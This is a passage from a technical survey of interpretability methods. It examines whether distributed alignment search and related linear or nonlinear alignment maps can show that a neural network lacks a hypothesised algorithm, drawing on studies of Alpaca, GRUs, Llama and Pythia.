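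The choice of token positions matters more for the midpoint. The prompt gives both bounds before the price, and Wu and colleagues searched from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. That range suits the boundary algorithms, since Alpaca cannot compare the price with anything until it has read it. But a midpoint depends only on the bounds, so Alpaca could compute it at the upper bound's token, and attention heads could retrieve information from there when the price arrives. Wu and colleagues searched only one earlier position, the token immediately before the price, as a control where they expected to find nothing. That expectation is reasonable for the boundary variables, but Alpaca could already have a midpoint by then.

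Each run also intervened at a single site. Li and colleagues edited several layers of the Othello network instead, because later layers can use information that a single edit leaves unchanged. In one example, they flipped a disc in the board state represented at layer 5, and the probe decoded the original colour again at layer 6. Their edits worked best when repeated at five successive layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the network's predictions changed. Someone who edited one layer and saw no effect might have concluded that the network does not use the board state.

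Subspace size is less of a concern in the Alpaca study than in many others, because Boundless DAS learns it. The only restriction was that two variables searched for together had to have subspaces of equal size, which doesn't affect the midpoint algorithm, since it has only one variable. In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, far more than the single direction that some studies fix in advance.

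Training can also miss a good rotation by getting stuck in a local optimum, a rotation that no small turn improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. Wu and colleagues kept the best of three runs, which gives some protection, but how much depends on how often a single run succeeds. Three independent runs all miss a good rotation 12.5% of the time if each has a one-in-two chance of finding it, and 51% of the time if each has a one-in-five chance. Nobody knows the success rate for a midpoint in Alpaca, because measuring it would require a similar network known to contain one.

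### Why searching everywhere is not an option

More computing power would close some of these gaps. With a prompt of 80 tokens, Alpaca has 32 × 80 = 2,560 sites, so three runs at each site would take 7,680 runs per algorithm, which is a lot of computation but possible. But if the network spreads a variable over two sites, there are about 3.3 million pairs to try, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sites allowed.

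In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a method could find circuits, meaning subsets of a network's neurons, without trying the subsets one by one. They considered multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of plain layers of neurons. One problem they studied was to find a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the whole network on a single given input. A network with only 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets.

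Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem and many related ones are NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problems remain hard even for shallow networks. Many are also hard to approximate, whether the method is allowed to return a somewhat larger circuit or to fail on a small share of cases.

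Some less demanding searches are tractable. For example, a researcher can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would stop it from doing so, if the circuit may also include unnecessary neurons.

These are worst-case results, and the networks people train may be easier to search. They also concern sets of neurons instead of rotations, so they do not prove that finding the best rotation is hard. But they give no reason to expect an efficient general method for proving that a network lacks a given mechanism. DAS avoids the enumeration by following a gradient, so it is not guaranteed to find the best alignment.

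### Discovering an algorithm without proposing one

If the main obstacle is that people must think of the algorithm, a program could look for it instead. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, propose a method that learns a high-level model from the activity of the neurons alone. It looks for a small number of hidden factors through which every influence of one neuron on another passes. Each factor summarises the neurons that feed into it and helps determine the neurons it feeds.

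Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it. Recovering the factors from data requires further assumptions. Under the most distinctive, the anchor assumption, each factor has at least one neuron that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that receives input from it and no other factor. The researcher must also know the number of factors. Even then, the data determine each factor only up to a relabelling of its values, unless the functions connecting neurons and factors have a simple form, such as a linear one.

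The method worked fairly well on artificial systems that met the assumptions. Where theory allowed recovery up to a linear rescaling, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

Saulus and colleagues then tried the method on real networks, training five small ones, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3. The method learned three factors from the 96 neurons, and the researchers compared these with the concepts a person would use. As controls, they added divisibility by 5, 7 and 11, which are irrelevant to the task. They made the comparisons using ordinary correlation and the randomised dependence coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships.

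| Concept | Best correlation with a factor | Best dependence coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

When the researchers matched factors to concepts, the expected concepts had an average dependence coefficient of 0.72, compared with 0.07 for the controls. The result is convincing for divisibility by 2 but less so for divisibility by 3. The ordinary correlation for divisibility by 3 is no higher than for divisibility by 5, which is a control, and the dependence coefficient for the sum of the digits is only slightly higher than for that control.

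Saulus and colleagues say these results are difficult to interpret. The low agreement could mean that the method failed to recover a factor that is there, or that the networks don't test for divisibility by 3 the way people do. The networks might use a shortcut that works only for numbers up to one million, perhaps one that sometimes relies on divisibility by 5. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers compared the factors with concepts but did not intervene on the factors to see whether the answers changed.

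With this method, the researcher does not have to write down an algorithm before the search, but still has to recognise what the search returns by comparing it with a list of familiar concepts. If the Othello network had produced a factor for "mine", a researcher who compared it only with "black" and "white" would have found low agreement too.

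## Variables that a linear search cannot isolate

DAS swaps linear subspaces, so it can succeed only if the variable is encoded linearly at the site. This means that after some rotation, a group of coordinates holds the variable and nothing else that affects the output. A variable is encoded nonlinearly if the state determines its value and later layers depend on it, but no linear subspace isolates it. DAS will miss such a variable even at the right site and with the right algorithm.

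The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks store features linearly, where a feature is any property of the input that the network represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, up from 5 at the end of 2022. It distinguishes a strong version, in which networks store all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, in which they store some that way.

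Neither version of the hypothesis helps much in interpreting a failed search. The strong version implies that a linear search could find every variable, but it has counterexamples, including the recurrent networks described below. The weak version allows exceptions, and the missing variable may be one of them. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one feature in one model, at a given layer and on a given dataset, so that an experiment can refute it. Inferring absence from a failed linear search requires a specific claim of this kind.

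### Circles that lie in a plane

Some encodings look nonlinear but pose no difficulty for DAS. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, the idealised position of day $d$ is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

The circle of weekdays lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace that a rotation can find if the search allows two dimensions. Lee and colleagues list the circle among the counterexamples to the hypothesis because no single direction encodes the day of the week. If the base is Monday, at (1, 0), and the source is Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), copying both coordinates gives Thursday. Copying only the first gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. A search restricted to one dimension could therefore fail because its subspace was too small, even though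 the encoding is linear. Similarly, the helix that GPT-J uses for numbers fits in nine linear dimensions.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* confirms that DAS can isolate the day or month named in a question like "what month is six months after August?" The experiments tried subspaces of one to eight dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B. With eight dimensions, swapping the day or month just before the MLP at layer 18 gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. For example, moving October from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

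The same experiments show that a network can represent a concept as a circle without using that circle to calculate. For "six months after August", Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied this intermediate result into ordinary addition problems, the model usually answered with the sum, such as 14, and never with a month. Someone who expected the model to add months by moving around a twelve-month circle would have been looking for the wrong mechanism, even though the model does represent months as a circle.

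### A variable stored as a product

Suppose a network's state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1, and its output is the sign of their product. The algorithm under test has one variable, $V = ab$, which the state encodes nonlinearly, and it returns the value of $V$. Replacing $V$ with its value from a source input therefore makes the algorithm return the source's answer.

Copying $b$ alone gives a state with product $a_{\text{base}}\,b_{\text{source}}$. This equals the source's product only when base and source have the same $a$, which happens in half the pairs, so the swap does no better than chance.

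A rotation can also pick out a slanted direction, such as one at 30° to the $a$ axis. Take (1, 1) as the base, where $V$ is +1, and two sources where $V$ is −1. Replacing the base's component along this direction with that of (−1, 1) gives (−0.50, 0.13), whose product is negative, as predicted. Using (1, −1) instead gives (0.13, 0.50), whose product is still positive. The results differ because the two sources have different components along this direction, even though $V$ is the same for both. Across all 16 pairs of base and source, no single direction at any angle gets more than 75% right.

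| What the swap copies | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| $b$ alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best single direction | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| $ab$, with the state described as $(a, ab)$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The whole state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network computes $V$ perfectly on every input, yet the best direction scores 0.75. Even that score makes the direction seem more successful than it is, because it is right on only half of the pairs whose answer should change.

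Describing the state as $(a, ab)$ solves the problem. This description loses no information, because multiplying the two numbers gives back $b$. With base (1, 1) and source (−1, 1), the descriptions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying the second number into the base gives (1, −1), which translates back to the state (1, −1). Its product is −1, as the algorithm predicts, and $a$ keeps its value from the base. No rotation could produce this description, because its second coordinate is the product of the old ones.

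Swapping the whole state also scores 100%, but this is not evidence about $V$. The later layers receive exactly what they would have received on the source, so they give the source's answer, which is also what the algorithm predicts. The same swap would succeed in any network that answered the source correctly, so a swap can be informative only if it leaves part of the base state in place.

This network can also be described as storing $a$ and $b$ and computing their product later. A search for an algorithm with $a$ and $b$ as separate variables would succeed with ordinary linear swaps, much as the Othello search succeeded once the labels changed. A network that encodes one variable nonlinearly can therefore encode other, untested variables linearly.

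*solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring*, a LessWrong post, describes a small network built as a puzzle, with a feature hidden in this way. At one layer, linear readouts recover seven of the network's eight features but do no better than chance on the eighth, "country". The layer combines "country" with the feature "food" by exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. If the features are coded as +1 and −1, this is their product, up to a change of sign. The solvers found a nonlinear coordinate for "country", and swapping that coordinate flipped the network's output.

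### Recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a nonlinear encoding that nobody had designed. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single internal state, to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. All information about the sequence has to pass through the network's state after the last token. Even the smallest networks, with 48 and 64 numbers in their state, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences without an error, so the researchers knew that the tokens were in the state before they searched for them.

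The initial hypothesis was that the network's state has a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. The test used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns which dimensions belong to which position. If the hypothesis were correct, swapping the subspaces for chosen positions would replace the tokens at those positions and leave the others unchanged. The swaps worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the small ones.

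They then considered pairs of neighbouring tokens. While repeating a sequence, the network receives its own previous output as input, so it could look up the stored pair that begins with that token and output the second token. Subspaces for pairs explained the medium-sized networks but still not the smallest.

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
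| Linear subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Storage by magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The third hypothesis came from examining the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In the largest network, the gates for different parts of the state closed sharply at different times, so each part kept the token it had just received. In the network whose state had 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the same part of the state as the one before, but at a smaller scale.

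Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation and built a toy model to show how it works. Each token has a vector $e$, and the state is a sum in which each position has 0.4 times the weight of the one before:

$$h = e_{1} + 0.4\,e_{2} + 0.16\,e_{3} + \dots$$

Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). The sequence B, A, A gives the state (0.56, 1). B has the larger number, so the network outputs B and subtracts its vector, leaving (0.56, 0). Now A is larger, so the network outputs A and subtracts 0.4 times its vector. This leaves (0.16, 0), and the last output is A. The factor, 0.4 here, has to be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together cannot outweigh the current one.

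No linear subspace can hold only the token at position 2. If a subspace distinguishes A from B at position 2, it also distinguishes them at position 1, where the same vectors are 2.5 times as large. Swapping the subspace therefore also changes other positions.

To test the idea in the trained networks, the researchers replaced one token at a time by adding a scaled difference of two vectors:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),\qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+b$$

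Here $j$ is the position, $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are learned vectors for the old and new tokens, and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element by the scale $s_j$. $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are also learned, and $\gamma$ makes the scale shrink with position. The intervention produced the intended sequence 83% of the time in the smallest networks and 87% in those with 64 numbers. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removed the exponential shrinking, accuracy was 21%.

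Csordás and colleagues also tested whether DAS works on such small networks. They trained networks of the same sizes that did not receive their previous outputs while repeating, which removed the feedback the onion scheme depends on. In the version with 64 numbers, DAS found subspaces for pairs with 95% accuracy, while the magnitude intervention managed only 41%. So at this size, DAS can find a linear encoding when there is one. The control is less useful for networks with 48 numbers, where DAS reached only 18% and the network itself had trouble with the task.

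The larger networks probably differ because their states have more dimensions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and it is difficult to give each its own direction in a 64-dimensional state. Storage by magnitude requires only 30 distinguishable directions. The magnitude intervention also worked in the largest networks, where linear swaps were nearly perfect. Csordás and colleagues think the intervention can approximate these networks' sharper gates by combining several rates of decay, so its success there does not show that those networks rely on magnitude.

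On the networks with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a standard nonlinear probe recovered 4%, while a probe built to peel off one token at a time recovered 97%. Trying the standard nonlinear probe would therefore not have shown the researchers that the linear probe had missed the sequences. They kept looking because the networks succeeded at the task. In most searches, good performance does not show that the variable is present, because the network could have solved the task without it.

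These networks are small and were trained on an artificial task, and the onion scheme suits only information that the network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models may face similar pressure because they have to fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small state.

### Nonlinear methods on language models

If nonlinear encodings are common in language models, nonlinear searches should find variables that DAS misses. The two entries in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe give some evidence of this. For the attributes of cities in Llama-3.1 8B, DAS scored 64% at its best layer for a city's country and 70% for its language. A variant that passed the features through a simple nonlinear function scored 79% on both. A more flexible version that used a small neural network did about equally well.

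The gain may not come from nonlinear encodings, though. Arad and colleagues note that the more flexible entry used its extra network only during training. If its final swap was linear, then DAS's training had failed to find a better rotation. For the carried 1 in addition, the simpler nonlinear variant did no better than DAS, and both reached 65% at their best layer. This would make sense if Llama adds by angles and does not represent a carry.

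Two papers from May 2026 use other nonlinear interventions. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the internal states at layer 28 over all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages in order. To move the model from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced its state with 50 successive points along this curve. They compared this with linear steering, which follows the straight line between the same end points.

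Along the curve, the model's answer moved through Wednesday and Thursday in order. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words together sometimes had more probability than any single answer. The researchers measured how far the model's outputs strayed, over each whole path, from those it gives without intervention:

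| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for internal states that would produce it. The path through these states followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight path did. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight path.

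This is good evidence that straight lines are the wrong way to move between values, but weaker evidence that DAS would miss the variables. DAS uses interchange interventions, which replace one naturally occurring value with another and so skip the intermediate points where linear steering goes wrong. The researchers also fitted the curves within a 64-dimensional linear subspace, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* isolates weekdays and months in the same model with eight dimensions.

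Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that the points between the days mean anything. When they repeated the steering at layer 2, before most of the model's computation, the output stayed almost constant near each day and changed quickly in between. They suspect that steering at layer 28 looked smooth because that layer is so close to the output.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days on the weekday circle represent the time of day. Moving halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size outside the plane of the circle shifted it by one to two hours. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. The model thus represents day and hour in nearly separate linear subspaces, as a linear swap requires. However, weekdays are discrete, and Gupta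 and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

The other May paper, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026), replaced the rotation with an invertible nonlinear function and tested it on one behaviour of two chat models. The nonlinear function had a large effect, while a linear map trained in the same way had almost none. Established linear methods achieved comparable effects by changing the state in many more places. The result therefore suggests that a nonlinear map can capture more at a single site, but not that linear methods cannot change the behaviour.

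### How safe the linear assumption is

There are good reasons to expect linear encodings in most cases. Much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so the next layer can use a linearly encoded feature directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that many networks repeatedly rescale their internal states, which may favour features that depend on direction instead of size. This would make onion representations less likely in transformers. Linear encoding need not run out of room either, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and read linearly may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. But the small GRUs show that training can produce a different encoding when space is limited.

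Lee and colleagues list many linear encodings, including those of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and the latitude and longitude of places. For many of these, changing the network's state along the encoding's direction changes the output as expected. The proofs they review show why training favours linear structure in the final layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

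The literature probably overstates how common linear encodings are. Most methods can find only linear ones, so a nonlinearly encoded variable tends to appear as a failed search or not at all. Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is converging on such methods. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but defends linear methods as useful approximations.

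Frequency in the training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe work on GPT-J and OLMo that found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often occur together in text, but none between companies and their chief executives, which rarely do. Earlier work had found that models could know both kinds of fact well. If the link with frequency extends to other variables, linear encodings are a safer assumption for familiar concepts than for the intermediate results of a calculation, such as the midpoint of two prices in Alpaca. The helix makes it plausible that a language model would store such a number linearly, but nobody has tested whether Alpaca does.

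Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that because networks compute nonlinear functions, there is no reason in principle why they should store information linearly. A search that allowed any invertible map could find variables stored nonlinearly, but under the conditions of their theorem, it would also match every network to every algorithm. Muratore and Mathis therefore use only linear maps, accepting that they may miss some variables so that a successful search remains informative.

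## Why allowing any encoding does not solve the problem

A more flexible alignment map can isolate a variable that no rotation can. In the example of a variable stored as a product, describing the state $(a, b)$ as $(a, ab)$ raised the share of correct swaps from 75% to 100%. But the same map can also find a variable that the network never uses.

A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how this happens. It solves hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. Let $m_1$ be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let $m_2$ be the same for the second pair. The right answer is the product $m_1m_2$, where 1 means true and −1 means false. The circuit computes this product from the four objects in a single step, stores it as $d_2$ and outputs it. It also stores $m_1$ as $d_1$, but changing $d_1$ never changes the answer because nothing later in the circuit depends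 on it.

The state $(d_1, d_2)$ can now be described as $(d_1, d_1d_2)$, using the same map as before. Because $d_1d_2 = m_1m_1m_2 = m_2$, the new description has one coordinate for each variable of the natural two-step algorithm. If both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source, the answer to each is true. The base is described as (1, 1) and the source as (−1, −1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (−1, 1), which corresponds to the state (−1, −1), and the circuit outputs false. The algorithm also outputs false, because after the same change only the second pair counts as matching.

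Every other swap also gives the predicted answer, so IIA is 1. The swaps succeed because translating the description back into a state changes $d_2$, the number the circuit outputs. Geiger and colleagues use the circuit to ask whether such a match should count as carrying out the algorithm.

### A perfect map for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists for any algorithm that solves the network's task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

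1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, because there are only countably many finite strings.
2. No two inputs give the same internal state at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, if we ignore the rounding that computers do.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that would make the network give it. Language models with large vocabularies could break this rule in theory, but they seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.
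4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, there is an invertible map for which every interchange intervention gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, in two stages. The first stage gives each state that real inputs produce a new description, in which no two states share a value in any coordinate. A single coordinate is therefore enough to identify the whole input, and with it the value of any variable of the algorithm. There are enough distinct values because the states are countable and the real numbers are not.

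The second stage deals with swaps. After a swap, one coordinate has the source's serial number and the rest have the base's. No real input has this combination, so nothing yet determines which state it translates back into. The proof assigns it a state for which the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer. There are uncountably many such states, so each combination can have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

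Suppose a network answers every price question correctly. For the base and source in the worked example at the start, the two-variable algorithm predicts yes and the midpoint algorithm predicts no. If the base's serial number is 0.17 and the source's is 0.52, the swapped description has 0.52 in one coordinate and 0.17 in the others. One map matches the two-variable algorithm by translating this description into a state that makes the network output yes, and another matches the midpoint algorithm by translating it into a state that makes the network output no. Both maps score 100% because each effectively contains a table of its algorithm's answers, and neither depends on how the network compares prices.

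The theorem implies that when any map is allowed, neither a successful search nor a failed one shows whether the network uses the algorithm. A perfect map exists either way, so an unrestricted search can fail only because training did not find the map or because one of the theorem's assumptions was false.

### Older arguments from philosophy

Philosophers had already met a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system carry out a computation. On an early account, a system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's successive states to those of the computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object would then carry out every finite automaton, a simple machine that steps through a fixed set of states. In 1992, John Searle argued that the wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar. These became known as triviality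 arguments, because on such an account it would be trivially true that a system carries out a given computation.

Geiger and colleagues point out that these arguments treated the state of a computation as an undivided whole and required very little of the mapping. David Chalmers replied that each part of the computation must correspond to a separate part of the system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. It also requires the right results under interventions, which a list of the wall's successive states cannot provide.

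The 2025 theorem shows that even these demands are too weak if the parts can come from any re-description of the system. The serial-number map has a separate coordinate for each variable and gives the right result under every interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation therefore limits which re-descriptions are allowed. They think the question of which to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction, so it matters whether an account of a network still holds in conditions its author did not use to build it.

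### What flexible maps find in practice

A map can exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible network, which can be run backwards exactly, and made it more flexible by adding layers or widening them.

The first tests used networks with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the natural algorithm fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS study. This had seemed to show where the network stores its variables, but with a ten-layer nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in all three layers. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%.

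The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The task was to predict a name, such as "Juana" after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

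The most direct test used networks whose algorithm was known. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the answer was true if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did. One algorithm, "and-or", checks whether the second pair matches and whether either of the others does, and answers true if both checks succeed. The other, "and-or-and", checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers true if either check succeeds. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, with the algorithm's variables stored in the second layer, and then searched each network for both algorithms.

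| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA with rotations | IIA with nonlinear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | And-or-and | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| And-or-and | And-or | about 0.75 | almost 1.00 |
| And-or | And-or | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| And-or | And-or-and | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

Rotations distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one in both networks, while the nonlinear maps barely did. The rotations had an advantage because training had placed the variables in whole neurons, the simplest possible encoding. The experiment doesn't show that rotations would do as well on a network trained without a prescribed encoding.

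### Missing real mechanisms or finding false ones

If $C_1$ is a class of maps and $C_2$ is a larger class that contains it, then

$$\max_{R\in C_1}\mathrm{IIA}(A,s,R)\;\le\;\max_{R\in C_2}\mathrm{IIA}(A,s,R)$$

This is true whether or not the network uses algorithm $A$. A larger class misses fewer real mechanisms, but it also gives higher scores to algorithms the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose the class.

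The choice would be easier if we knew how often language models store variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, which is some reason to accept the limits of linear maps. But a researcher who found such an example with a flexible map would have to show that the map had not created it.

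In networks that learned the task with three pairs without being steered towards either algorithm, rotations matched "and-or-and" fairly well early in training but worse later, at least in the last two layers. The nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks may have begun with a simple encoding and then moved to a nonlinear one. But the networks may instead have stopped using the algorithm, and nobody can yet tell which happened, because the nonlinear maps would match almost anything.

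### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, because it relies on complete knowledge of the network's states and of how the network responds to each. A map trained on limited examples might not be able to do the same. In the experiment on names, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names absent from the training data, they could no longer match the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well.

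The test with new names therefore distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't. It is harder to tell which of two algorithms a capable network uses. In the networks trained on a known algorithm, the nonlinear maps matched the wrong algorithm even when the test inputs were freshly drawn random numbers. A useful test has to change something that the map could have relied on, and it isn't always obvious what that is.

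Another check is to run the method on an untrained network, which shows how much agreement it can produce when there is no mechanism to find. Agreement on Wu and colleagues' untrained LLaMA model collapsed in robustness checks that the rotations learned on Alpaca had survived. This control is needed for rotations as well as for flexible maps, because rotations in the Pythia experiments sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that even a rotation may partly learn the task itself. That could also partly explain why the best score on Alpaca was above Alpaca's own accuracy.

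Flexible searches can also fail when a perfect map exists. The third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem suggests that some map should match it. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same internal state among the 1.28 million they checked, so the information was probably still there. With only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map reached an IIA of over 0.99 on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 0.55 even on its training data. In the third layer, the closest states with the same values for the two equality variables were about 45 times closer together than the closest states with different values. The network had placed inputs that it treats alike close together, and the map lacked the capacity to separate them.

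Stopping too soon can have the same effect. In one run on an untrained Pythia model, the map's training loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a failure.

### Lessons from the debate on probes

Researchers who trained probes had the same difficulty several years earlier. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property itself, so its success is weak evidence of what the network represents, while a weak probe may miss a property that is there. Some researchers proposed comparing a probe's accuracy when trained on the real labels with its accuracy when trained on arbitrary ones. Others proposed plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity instead of reporting a single score, or measuring the length of the description needed to specify both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say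 that none of these settled the debate.

Still, researchers can apply the remedies to alignment maps. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training began. The model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later in training, and the rotations' score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Reporting the simplest map that works at each checkpoint would show this change, which is not visible in the eight-layer map's score.

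Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations are the right choice because they fail when the model fails, but say they cannot justify it formally. We also can't infer from this pattern which algorithm a capable model uses, because a model that solved the task in some other way would produce the same rise in accuracy.

### The search for a carried 1

These problems affect real searches, such as the search for the carried 1 in addition. Llama-3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and it is reasonable to hypothesize that it uses the algorithm taught in schools, which includes a carry. But searches based on rotations could not find a carry variable.

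In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried a slightly more flexible map. It first rotates the whole state, as DAS does, then applies an invertible two-by-two matrix to two of the rotated coordinates and swaps the first of the two. The matrix is the only addition to DAS, and the whole map is still linear.

The extra matrix matters because it separates reading from writing. Swapping one coordinate changes the base state as follows:

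$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w$$

The swap measures how far source and base differ along a direction $r$, then moves the base state by a matching amount along a direction $w$. A rotation requires $r$ and $w$ to be the same, while a general linear map only requires $r\cdot w = 1$. This freedom is useful when a network stores two variables along directions that are not at right angles, because a swap that reads and writes along the same direction will then disturb one variable while changing the other.

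The researchers trained the map on 34,400 pairs, at the last token of the problem, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has none, swapping the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. This time the search succeeded, and swaps with the new map had the predicted effect much more reliably than swaps with rotations, especially at layer 20. On its own, this result would suggest that the rotations missed a real carry variable because they were a little too restrictive.

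Three further tests suggest otherwise. In the first, the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and let the model finish the calculation. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average of 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13. The drop is slightly larger than for random subspaces but much smaller than losing the carry should cause. If the digits are random, the units digits produce a carry in 45% of problems, so a model that had lost the carry should get a large share of its answers wrong. The test isn't conclusive, because other components may compensate for the removed subspace.

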